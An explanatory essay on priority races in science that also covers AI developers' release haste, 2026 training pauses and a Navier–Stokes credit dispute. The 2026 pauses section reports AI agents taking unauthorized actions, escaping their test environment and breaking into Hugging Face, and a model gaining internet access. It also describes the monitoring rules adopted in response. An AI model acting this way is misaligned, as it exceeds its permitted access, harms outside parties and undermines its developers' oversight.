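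Commercial rivals have some reason to be careful that He Jiankui lacked. A company can still make money if it comes second, and its customers may pay more for a safer service. One injured child could also ruin the market for every company, as He Jiankui warned the CRISPR conference. But a company would bear only part of the harm to that child. Some companies can also afford to wait longer than others. Nucleus already earns money from screening, while a start-up with nothing else to sell must show investors progress before its funds run out, even if it has no rivals.

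## Sharing credit, protecting runners-up and announcing together

Scientists have tried several ways to ease the fear of losing a priority race. Journals have promised not to reject a paper for coming second, authors have put dated claims on record before peer review, and rivals have agreed to announce together. These measures were meant to make research better or fairer. Of the arrangements described here, only the 1974 pause in genetic engineering was meant to keep people safe.

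### What journals promise a runner-up

Many journals reject a paper if someone else has just published the same result, so a team has to finish both its work and peer review before its rivals. According to *An Editor's rave review*, well-connected laboratories that hear of a competing paper can sometimes get an editor to speed up their own paper. *Genes & Development* removed the reason for doing this by no longer rejecting papers that a rival had scooped during review.

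Other journals have since made similar promises on different terms. By 2016, EMBO Press, which publishes five life-science journals, was offering protection from the day authors posted a preprint (a version of a paper made public before peer review), provided they submitted the paper within four months, as Niven explains in *Preprints* (2016). EMBO's *New policies on preprints and extended scooping protection* (2021) applied the same four-month period across 17 journals to papers that had gone through Review Commons, a shared review service.

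*eLife* set no fixed period for protecting runners-up. Marder, its deputy editor, wrote in *Scientific Publishing* (2017) that the journal should not penalize a paper because a similar one had come out a few weeks or months earlier. *Publishing in the time of COVID-19* (Eisen, Akhmanova and colleagues, 2020) confirmed that a rival's earlier preprint would not count against a paper either. *PLOS Biology* chose six months in its editorial *The importance of being second* (2018), and PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to its *Making strides in research reporting* (2021). *Nature Communications* announced a more cautious version in *Strength in numbers* (2020).

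| Journal | When editors disregard a rival's paper | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| EMBO Press, 2016 | If it appears after the team posts a preprint | The team must submit within four months of posting |
| *eLife*, 2017 and 2020 | If both groups were working at the same time | No fixed period |
| *PLOS Biology*, 2018 | If it appears up to six months before the team submits | Editors may accept later papers |
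| *Nature Communications*, 2020 | If it appears during review or revision | Editors judge earlier rival papers case by case |

When protection starts matters more than how long it lasts. If it starts when a team submits its paper or posts a preprint, the team still has to race to that step. Under the PLOS policy, a team can lose the race, read the winner's paper and still spend months on its remaining controls.

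Six months won't be enough for everyone. In the protein archive, the runners-up furthest behind the winner lost the most citations, and teams still working when a rival's structure came out took much longer to finish their own. The policy therefore helps teams that finish close behind the winner more than those that stand to lose the most.

The runner-up also has to meet the usual standards. PLOS Biology's *Journal Information* calls for the second paper to be at least as rigorous as the first, and PLOS's *Complementary Research* tells authors to cite and discuss the paper that scooped them. At *eLife*, the promise is now needed only when editors decide what to review, because since 31 January 2023 the journal has published every paper it reviews, along with the reviews.

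### Has scoop protection slowed anyone down?

*Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped* (Kim and Corn, 2018) describes the best-documented case. Jacob Corn's laboratory in California had found that some RNA molecules used to guide CRISPR set off an immune response in cells. On 23 February 2018, two days after finishing the paper's text, Corn learned that Jin-Soo Kim's laboratory in South Korea had published much the same result. Corn assumed the work would go unpublished. An editor at *PLOS Biology* then told him about the new policy, and his team submitted the paper on 26 February. The journal published it that July.

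The policy allowed a good paper to be published and gave readers an independent check on Kim's. But Corn hadn't heard of it until he had lost the race, so it can't have affected how fast his laboratory worked. His team did no further experiments after seeing Kim's paper. The case is evidence that scoop protection saves finished work, which is easier than persuading people not to rush.

Larger-scale evidence is missing. PLOS's *The importance of being second*, a blog post that reused the editorial's title, described the scooped studies at *PLOS Biology* as thorough and of high quality, but gave no count of them and no comparison with other papers. The EMBO and *eLife* announcements don't give numbers either. The Protein Data Bank would allow a fairer test, since its quality scores don't depend on editors' impressions. Researchers could check whether first structures of important proteins improved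 after the policies began, though teams usually don't know which journal will take their paper while they are still working on it.

Hill and Stein traced most of the runner-up's lost citations to publication in a less prominent journal. If every journal ignored who came first, the runner-up's share might therefore rise from about 0.8 to 0.96, and in the race model teams certain of a rival would work for about 2.7 years instead of two. But structural biologists expect a much smaller share than runners-up actually get, and in the model this mistake shortens their work by nearly a year. Convincing them of the true figure might therefore slow them down more than any change in journal policy, and it would be cheaper.

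Scoop protection could also draw more scientists to problems that many already study. Corn worried about "me-too" research by laboratories that start once they know the answer, but thought the short window would discourage it. According to Lab Manager's *Reforming the 'Scoop' System That Hurts Science*, some protected scientists in Tiokhin's simulation kept working on questions that others had already answered, so the group as a whole studied fewer questions.

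### Preprints and Registered Reports

Researchers can secure a claim without waiting for a journal by posting a preprint, which carries a public date from the day it goes up. Journal publication can take about four months even when the first journal accepts the paper, and years when the paper goes through several journals (Penfold and Polka, 2020, *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints*). Paul Ginsparg, who helped launch the main physics preprint server in 1991, told the organization ASAPbio that scooping "can't happen" there because physicists accept the posting date as proof of priority.

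Biologists have been less sure about posting preprints. EMBO quotes the managing editor of Review Commons as saying that authors who hesitate to post mainly fear getting scooped, since a rival could read the preprint and rush to publish in a journal first. Such scooping seems to be rare. *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* reports that in a 2019 survey by the biology server bioRxiv, only 0.7 per cent of respondents said a preprint had kept them out of their preferred journal. However, scientists with the most to fear from rivals may never have posted a preprint, so their risk could be higher.

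Preprints protect a team from a slow reviewer, but they don't reduce the reward for being first, and they may even make rushing more worthwhile. Review times are unpredictable, so finishing two weeks before a rival often makes no difference to who publishes first in a journal, but it does decide who posts a preprint first. Similarly, in the models of dangerous races, racers took more risks when a small lead was more likely to decide the winner. Eisen and colleagues evidently saw this danger, because they extended *eLife*'s protection so that authors wouldn't feel pressured to post too early. Whether preprints have made biologists' work hastier is still an open question.

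Registered Reports go further by having the journal decide whether to publish a study before the results exist. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers can still ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the outcome, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Tiokhin and Derex published their tile game this way. Once a journal has accepted a plan, the team shouldn't lose its place if a rival publishes first, so it has much less reason to stop collecting data early.

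The measured benefit of Registered Reports concerns bias rather than haste. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt.

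Psychologists worry that filing a plan could get them scooped. In a survey described in *Registered report*, 37 per cent of those who had never preregistered a study feared this, while 4.7 per cent of those who had done so (nine people) reported being scooped. The survey doesn't establish that rivals had copied their plans, and researchers can keep a plan private for a time while keeping a record of when they filed it. The need to know the research question in advance is harder to get around. Corn's laboratory made its discovery by accident, so no journal could have accepted a plan for it beforehand.

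### Rivals who agree not to race

Structural biologists used to announce when they had grown crystals of a protein, and other teams usually left that protein alone. Hill and Stein point out that this is close to the ideal rule in their model, because competition helps while nobody knows who can get a project started, and only causes haste after that. Nobody wrote the rule down or formally enforced it. It broke down as more scientists joined the field and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and structural biologists became secretive.

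Pairs of rivals still make their own agreements. Marder reported that laboratories were increasingly submitting papers to *eLife* together instead of competing. The preprinting guide describes a group that saw a rival's preprint and got in touch, and the two papers came out in the same journal. Three famous joint announcements show what can keep rivals to such agreements.

**Darwin and Wallace, 1858.** Wallace, who was collecting specimens in what is now Indonesia, sent Darwin an essay on natural selection and asked him to show it to the geologist Charles Lyell. Darwin did so, and told Lyell that he would rather burn his whole book than have anyone think he had behaved in a paltry spirit. Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker arranged a joint reading at the Linnean Society in London on 1 July. The Society's secretary read extracts from Darwin's unpublished work first, then Wallace's essay.

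Darwin gave up the chance to announce the theory alone. Wallace did too, without knowing it, because a letter would have taken months to reach him and nobody waited for his consent. He later said he was pleased. Darwin could have withheld Wallace's essay, but Hooker had read Darwin's 1844 account of the theory, so Darwin could prove his independence without cheating. Wallace had no opportunity to defect. Sharing the credit did not slow Darwin down. He put aside the long book he had been writing and published a shorter one, *On the Origin of Species*, in November 1859.

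The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In 1998, Craig Venter's new company, Celera, said it would sequence the genome in three years, and the public project brought forward its plans for a rough draft. Talks on collaborating collapsed early in 2000, largely over who could use Celera's data. Ari Patrinos, an official at the US Department of Energy, then invited Venter and Francis Collins, the head of the public project, to talk privately at his house. On 26 June, Venter and Collins announced their drafts together at the White House with President Clinton.

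Each side gave up the claim to have won. Neither had a finished genome, so announcing alone would have invited the other side to point out the gaps. Both also wanted to end a damaging public quarrel. The truce covered little else, and the two sides fell out again over access to Celera's data. They published in different journals in February 2001, though within a day of each other.

The agreement also replaced pressure from a rival with pressure from a deadline. John Sulston, who led the British part of the public project, recalled that the organizers picked 26 June because Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, were both free that day. The sequence that the public project published the following February still had about 150,000 gaps. The project called it a draft and kept working, and by 2004 it had reduced the number of gaps to 341.

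**The Higgs boson, 2012.** CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, planned from the start for two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, to look for the Higgs boson with different detectors on the same collider. On 4 July 2012, both teams presented their results at the same CERN seminar. Each had a signal of about five standard deviations, the physicists' usual threshold for a discovery. Chance alone would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. Their papers appeared in the same issue of *Physics Letters B*.

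Each team gave up the chance to announce alone, but it would have gained little by announcing first. CERN ran the collider and organized the seminar, and both teams were getting data at about the same rate, so the other could have responded with its own result within days. A member also couldn't speak for a team of some 3,000 people without the team's internal approval. In April 2011, someone had leaked an ATLAS note describing a possible signal, which disappeared when the team examined more data. Teams at Fermilab, near Chicago, were outside the arrangement and released their own, weaker evidence on 2 July.

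Of these arrangements, the one at CERN did the most for quality. The teams kept their analyses separate, so each result was a test of the other, and competition still gave them a reason to work hard. But the arrangement depended on a machine that nobody else could build, and few other fields have one.

### What sharing credit can cost

Hill and Stein don't recommend less competition in general, because the hope of winning makes scientists work harder and may attract the most able ones. Without Celera, for example, the genome project would probably have produced its draft later. But people can do careful work without a race, as the structural-genomics groups did. According to Kellogg Insight, these groups grew out of the Protein Structure Initiative, a program that had laboratories work through lists of proteins and received nearly $1 billion from the US government between 2000 and 2015. That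 approach suits a long list of similar tasks, but it is harder to see how it would produce an unexpected discovery like Corn's.

Private agreements also favour people who already know each other. If two laboratories submit together, a third that neither has heard of faces two earlier papers instead of one. Darwin's friends decided the order of the readings while Wallace was on the other side of the world. A published policy is fairer in this respect, because a newcomer can rely on it without knowing the editor. Rivals can also bargain over credit in ways that don't reflect who did the work, and a very large team still has to divide credit among its members. Each Higgs paper had nearly 3,000 authors, so a hiring committee had to find another way to judge what each had contributed.

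These measures don't remove deadlines or competition for grants. A postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends in three months can't use six months of scoop protection. Preprints help a little, because the researcher can show a committee finished work sooner. *Creating a smoother path to scientific publication* (Lemberger and Ryan, 2026) reports that EMBO now recognizes reviewed preprints when deciding who is eligible for its funding. None of these measures would have helped the CDC scientist who hurried to a noon meeting.

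### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues objected that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

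No law required scientists to comply, but several things made it easier. Only a few laboratories had mastered the technique, and its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter. Cohen also controlled a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carried foreign genes into bacteria, and sent it only to scientists who promised not to use it for the most worrying experiments. Britain's Medical Research Council told its own laboratories to stop. The signatories had asked for a pause only until an international meeting, so scientists who complied and their rivals all expected to lose months rather than years. Scientists almost everywhere seem to have kept to the pause.

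The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, with about 140 participants. They agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments and to replace the pause on the others with precautions that were stricter where the estimated danger was greater. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It began to relax them within a few years, as evidence grew that most of the work was much less dangerous than people had feared.

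For the same reason, nobody can show that the moratorium prevented an injury. But scientists did accept a delay to protect other people, and the rules that followed made precautions a condition of funding. None of the measures for sharing credit has achieved as much. There is no evidence that scoop protection, preprints, Registered Reports or joint announcements have made research safer.

In early 1977, soon after the new rules were introduced, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a group at Harvard to clone the gene for insulin. As the journalist Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that September, the San Francisco team used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified for such work. The scientists said they had misunderstood its status. They destroyed the clones, repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid and published that summer, ahead of Harvard. Nobody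 was hurt, and NIH certified the first plasmid a few months later. The mistake could have happened without a rival, but waiting for certification would have delayed the team in a race it badly wanted to win.

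## Evidence of haste in the release of frontier AI models

The scientists racing to clone insulin had to wait for a federal agency to certify their plasmid, but AI developers in the United States mostly decide for themselves how much to test a new model, and can choose to test less. This is a safety concern because a poorly tested model can harm both its users and people who never use it. Most of the evidence that developers have reduced testing is about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, and it may not apply to other developers.

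### Where the evidence comes from

A company's own documents are the best source for what it did and when, but they are less reliable about its reasons, and the company chooses what to disclose. In August 2026, after OpenAI announced that it had paused some training, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its AI agents took unauthorized actions (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

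Staff may know whether a test ended because the testers had finished or because the launch date had arrived. But they often speak anonymously, and those who fear a catastrophe may think any schedule is too fast. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, agreed about the danger but believed Anthropic was trying its best. Their quoted remarks concern the companies' overall direction, and neither man names a test that Anthropic skipped.

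Outside assessors have less to gain from a release, but they depend on the developer for access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations would start work inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and what they may publish. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Both programmes began too late for the assessors to observe the releases described here.

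### Shorter testing in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference, and that safety staff had no time to double-check their work. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

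In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its most powerful models, after allowing six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said the same month that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. This supports the claim that outsiders had little time, but not the claim that competition was the reason.

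OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since a computer can put thousands of test questions to a model overnight. However, one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Automated tests are good at finding problems that people have already thought of. A list of the tests that OpenAI ran on each model, and those it dropped, would be better evidence of its care than the number of days it spent testing.

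### Policies that mention rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". According to AINews, OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. It also promised that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would stay more protective than the industry's.

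The clause has some logic, because if a rival has already released a dangerous tool, OpenAI protects fewer people by holding back a similar one. A careful player in one of the formal race models likewise loses ground without making anyone safer. But a second unprotected system can still do harm that the first could not, especially if it is more capable. If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one could loosen the rules for all of them. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

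The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition might affect its safeguards, but it is only a permission, and using it would require a public announcement.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still held this view in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The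 US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the same argument about China for the United States as a whole.

This is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety rule, because Anthropic itself gave its rivals' conduct as the reason. However, the company gave up only a promise about the future, and it could still choose to pause.

Amodei also argues that competition can make developers more careful. When new recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", while accepting that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to have most force, and that staying there pushes others to race towards superintelligence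 as well (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

The spread of embedded evaluators fits Amodei's account. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI began its own programme two months later. But between those dates the White House had encouraged similar steps across the industry, so OpenAI may have had other reasons.

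### The pauses of 2026

Two companies stopped their own work in 2026 while their rivals continued, so not every developer simply releases every model as soon as it can.

| Period | Company | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for unreleased models | Unauthorized actions by its agents |
| Summer, for two weeks | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | A break-in by its agents at another company, and a new model's hacking ability |
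| 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI | Release of that model, GPT-6 Astra | Its hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| November to January, at least six weeks | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | Time to improve security and alignment |

OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had slowed down so that its monitoring and containment could catch up. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold even after the two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success. Under a new rule for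 later runs, described in Fortune (2026), automated monitors must raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must stop the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Astra's release is harder to interpret. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later. The company had been working on safeguards since early August, so the short interval doesn't show that it skipped any. But outsiders had only two days to consider the finding before the model went on sale.

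The companies gave up some of their lead in the year's remaining pauses. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though the company gave no figure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, about the November delay, that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

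Most of these pauses followed an incident or a worrying test result, so they show that the companies will stop after something goes wrong. Only the November delay was purely a precaution, by Anthropic's account. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and planned to move more than 100 others, according to 凤凰网. A company that only wanted good publicity could have announced a delay without reassigning so many staff.

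A company short of computing power may give up less than it seems by slowing down. In September, when OpenAI's Sam Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with staff, demand for Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Postponing a training run can free chips for customers. The shortage therefore makes OpenAI's pauses weaker evidence of sacrifice, though this doesn't mean it caused any of them.

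OpenAI has also made some checks routine. During its September pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document a reinforcement-learning run's safety before continuing it. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model had to pass one review before it moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the safety requirements.

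So developers do not release every model as fast as they can. But the pauses don't rule out an effect of competition, because the companies might have paused longer or more often without rivals.

### Shared limits and who would gain from them

On 30 November, the day that Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praised competition for driving progress and giving people a choice. But it proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They could loosen the limits as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that without such an agreement, careful developers would fall behind. Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company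 that didn't.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants legislation because a single company that abandoned its precautions could endanger everyone. His proposals include making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a first step. The company can still use the new model for safety research during that time.

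Many people suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic are serving their own interests. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June, within about two weeks, both companies published warnings about the speed of AI development, released their most powerful models to date and filed for stock-market listings. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want public favour and the power to set their own safety terms (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause.

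凤凰网 quotes a more specific accusation from David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology. Amodei says the rules he supports fall wholly or mainly on frontier developers. Sacks replied that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what today's largest models use. The total included later training, so a start-up that adapted a free model of that size might have to pay for audits and embedded evaluators, which a large developer could afford more easily.

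The proposals would help different companies. Fixed costs, such as audits, weigh most heavily on small developers. A limit on capability binds the most advanced developer first and gives the others time to catch up, so it would appeal most to a company that feared falling behind. If one company delays a release and its rivals don't have to, only the rivals benefit, unless the delay wins over customers, staff or politicians. Anthropic announced its six-week delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, too late to raise the price at which it first sold them.

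A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Altman and Amodei could sincerely fear an accident and also prefer a rule that protects their market. Suspicion about their motives is a better reason to examine the details of a rule, such as the 10²⁵ threshold, than to dismiss the danger.

### Models that stay inside the company

In *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources describe a growing conflict within Anthropic and OpenAI. They say many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which are far more capable than the public ones and hard to contain in tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

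These accounts are evidence of what staff believe, not of either company releasing a model against its own safety rules. With this many sources, the worry is unlikely to be confined to a few people. OpenAI replied that its new requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would not end the race, because a developer's own researchers are among a new model's most valuable users. They can use it to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train its successor.

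Delaying a model's release may do little to slow its developer down, depending on how long the developer's own researchers must wait to use the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model makes a company's research one and a half times as fast, and the company delays its release by 12 weeks to test it. If researchers use the model from the first day, they do work in those 12 weeks that would have taken 18 weeks without it. The company loses 12 weeks of sales but no research time. If researchers must wait 14 days, they do 17 weeks' work. If they must wait 90 days, they gain nothing from the model during the delay.

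Internal use can also hurt outsiders. Unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face break-in, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Developers' rules have often focused on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applied to released models, but to internally used ones only when the danger was that a model might evade oversight. More recently, Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring, according to 凤凰网.

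Rivals and governments also find it harder to observe internal models, which can make restraint harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's race model. If developers stopped releasing their best models, each would know less about how far ahead the others were and might hurry because of a wrong guess.

### How to tell whether a rival caused a shortcut

An investigator would first have to identify a safety step that the developer had planned, or that its own rules required, and then shortened or skipped. The best evidence of why would be schedules and messages from before the release, like those the *Columbia* inquiry used. People who describe a launch months later may blame a rival for a decision they made because of cost, an investor meeting or confidence in the model.

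Even a message that mentioned a rival would not show what the company would have done without that rival. The investigator could compare many releases by the same developer. Better automation should shorten tests whether or not a competitor is about to launch, so if the developer cut testing mainly when a rival's launch was near, competition would be the more likely cause. The comparison would have to account for how dangerous each model was and for dates that the developer had set for other reasons.

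No publicly known case meets this test. GPT-4o comes closest, because staff described compressed testing and a rival's conference gave executives a reason to hurry. But the accounts came from unnamed people, and OpenAI denied cutting corners. A fixed launch date also creates pressure, whatever the reason for choosing it. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing had become shorter, which could have been due to competition, automation or both.

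Anthropic's February decision has the clearest link to competitors, since the company stated that link itself. Evidence that Anthropic took a shortcut is missing. It would have to show that a model reached the point at which the old policy required a pause, and that Anthropic continued because a rival was close behind.

Embedded assessors could collect evidence of haste as events happen, if developers let them see launch schedules and internal messages as well as the models. They could record how long each test is planned to take before anyone knows a rival's launch date, then check whether the plan changes once they do.

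## AI companies competing for scientific credit

AI companies also race to make scientific discoveries, and in September 2026 one of these races ended in a bitter dispute over priority. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI proved that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it, which resolves the problem as the institute posed it.

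The result endangered nobody. The dispute was about credit, and many mathematicians also feared that nobody would take the time to understand why such theorems are true.

### From a rumour to a proof

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year on related problems. They worked together privately, using both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the method combines infinitely many flows, none of which blows up alone, into one that does. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, adds that the larger motions amplify the smaller ones until the smaller ones take over. But the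 method requires an outside force, which had always been too rough for the prize problem.

Buckmaster and Alpöge found a way to keep the force smooth in the Euler equations, a simpler set for fluids without friction. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) with Buckmaster's dates, as reported in The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) and by Quanta Magazine.

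| Date | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain their main Euler results | |
| 22 August | Have a computer-checked proof and start making it readable | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems and tries its model on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician about the rumour | Asks for details and offers computing resources |
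| 5 September | | Has a Navier–Stokes proof after 88 hours |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI | Finishes checking its proof and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Announce their results just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Announces its proof about 12 hours later |

The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium problem was wrong, although they had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI was trying to match a result that its rivals didn't have, much as the United States once built missiles to close a gap that didn't exist.

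OpenAI told some groups of AI agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to find a blowup. Nearly 100 agents first solved the Euler problem with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and shared the most useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

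### Did OpenAI use the pair's ideas?

Both sides agree that OpenAI began its effort because of a rumour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI also learned how to approach the problem.

Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else he knew of was working with smooth forces. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI turned to this approach after hearing about the pair's work. But OpenAI says it gave its agents all four versions of the institute's official problem, and the two that ask for a blowup allow a smooth force. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. So they could have found the approach without a leak.

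The pair had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and OpenAI uses some customers' data to train its models. Buckmaster says he asked whether it had trained the model on these sessions and got no answer. But in his public statement, quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone.

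OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but admitted it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, points out that removing a name from a conversation doesn't remove the mathematics. OpenAI later said its investigation found that the pair's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the whole project. The Pioneer notes that outsiders can't check the finding because OpenAI hasn't published the materials behind it or the agents' full logs.

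### The talks over authorship

OpenAI says it first offered the pair a joint announcement recognizing their priority, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, wrote to Alpöge that all the academic accolades would go to the pair. Bubeck learned on the 6 September call that the pair had solved a different problem.

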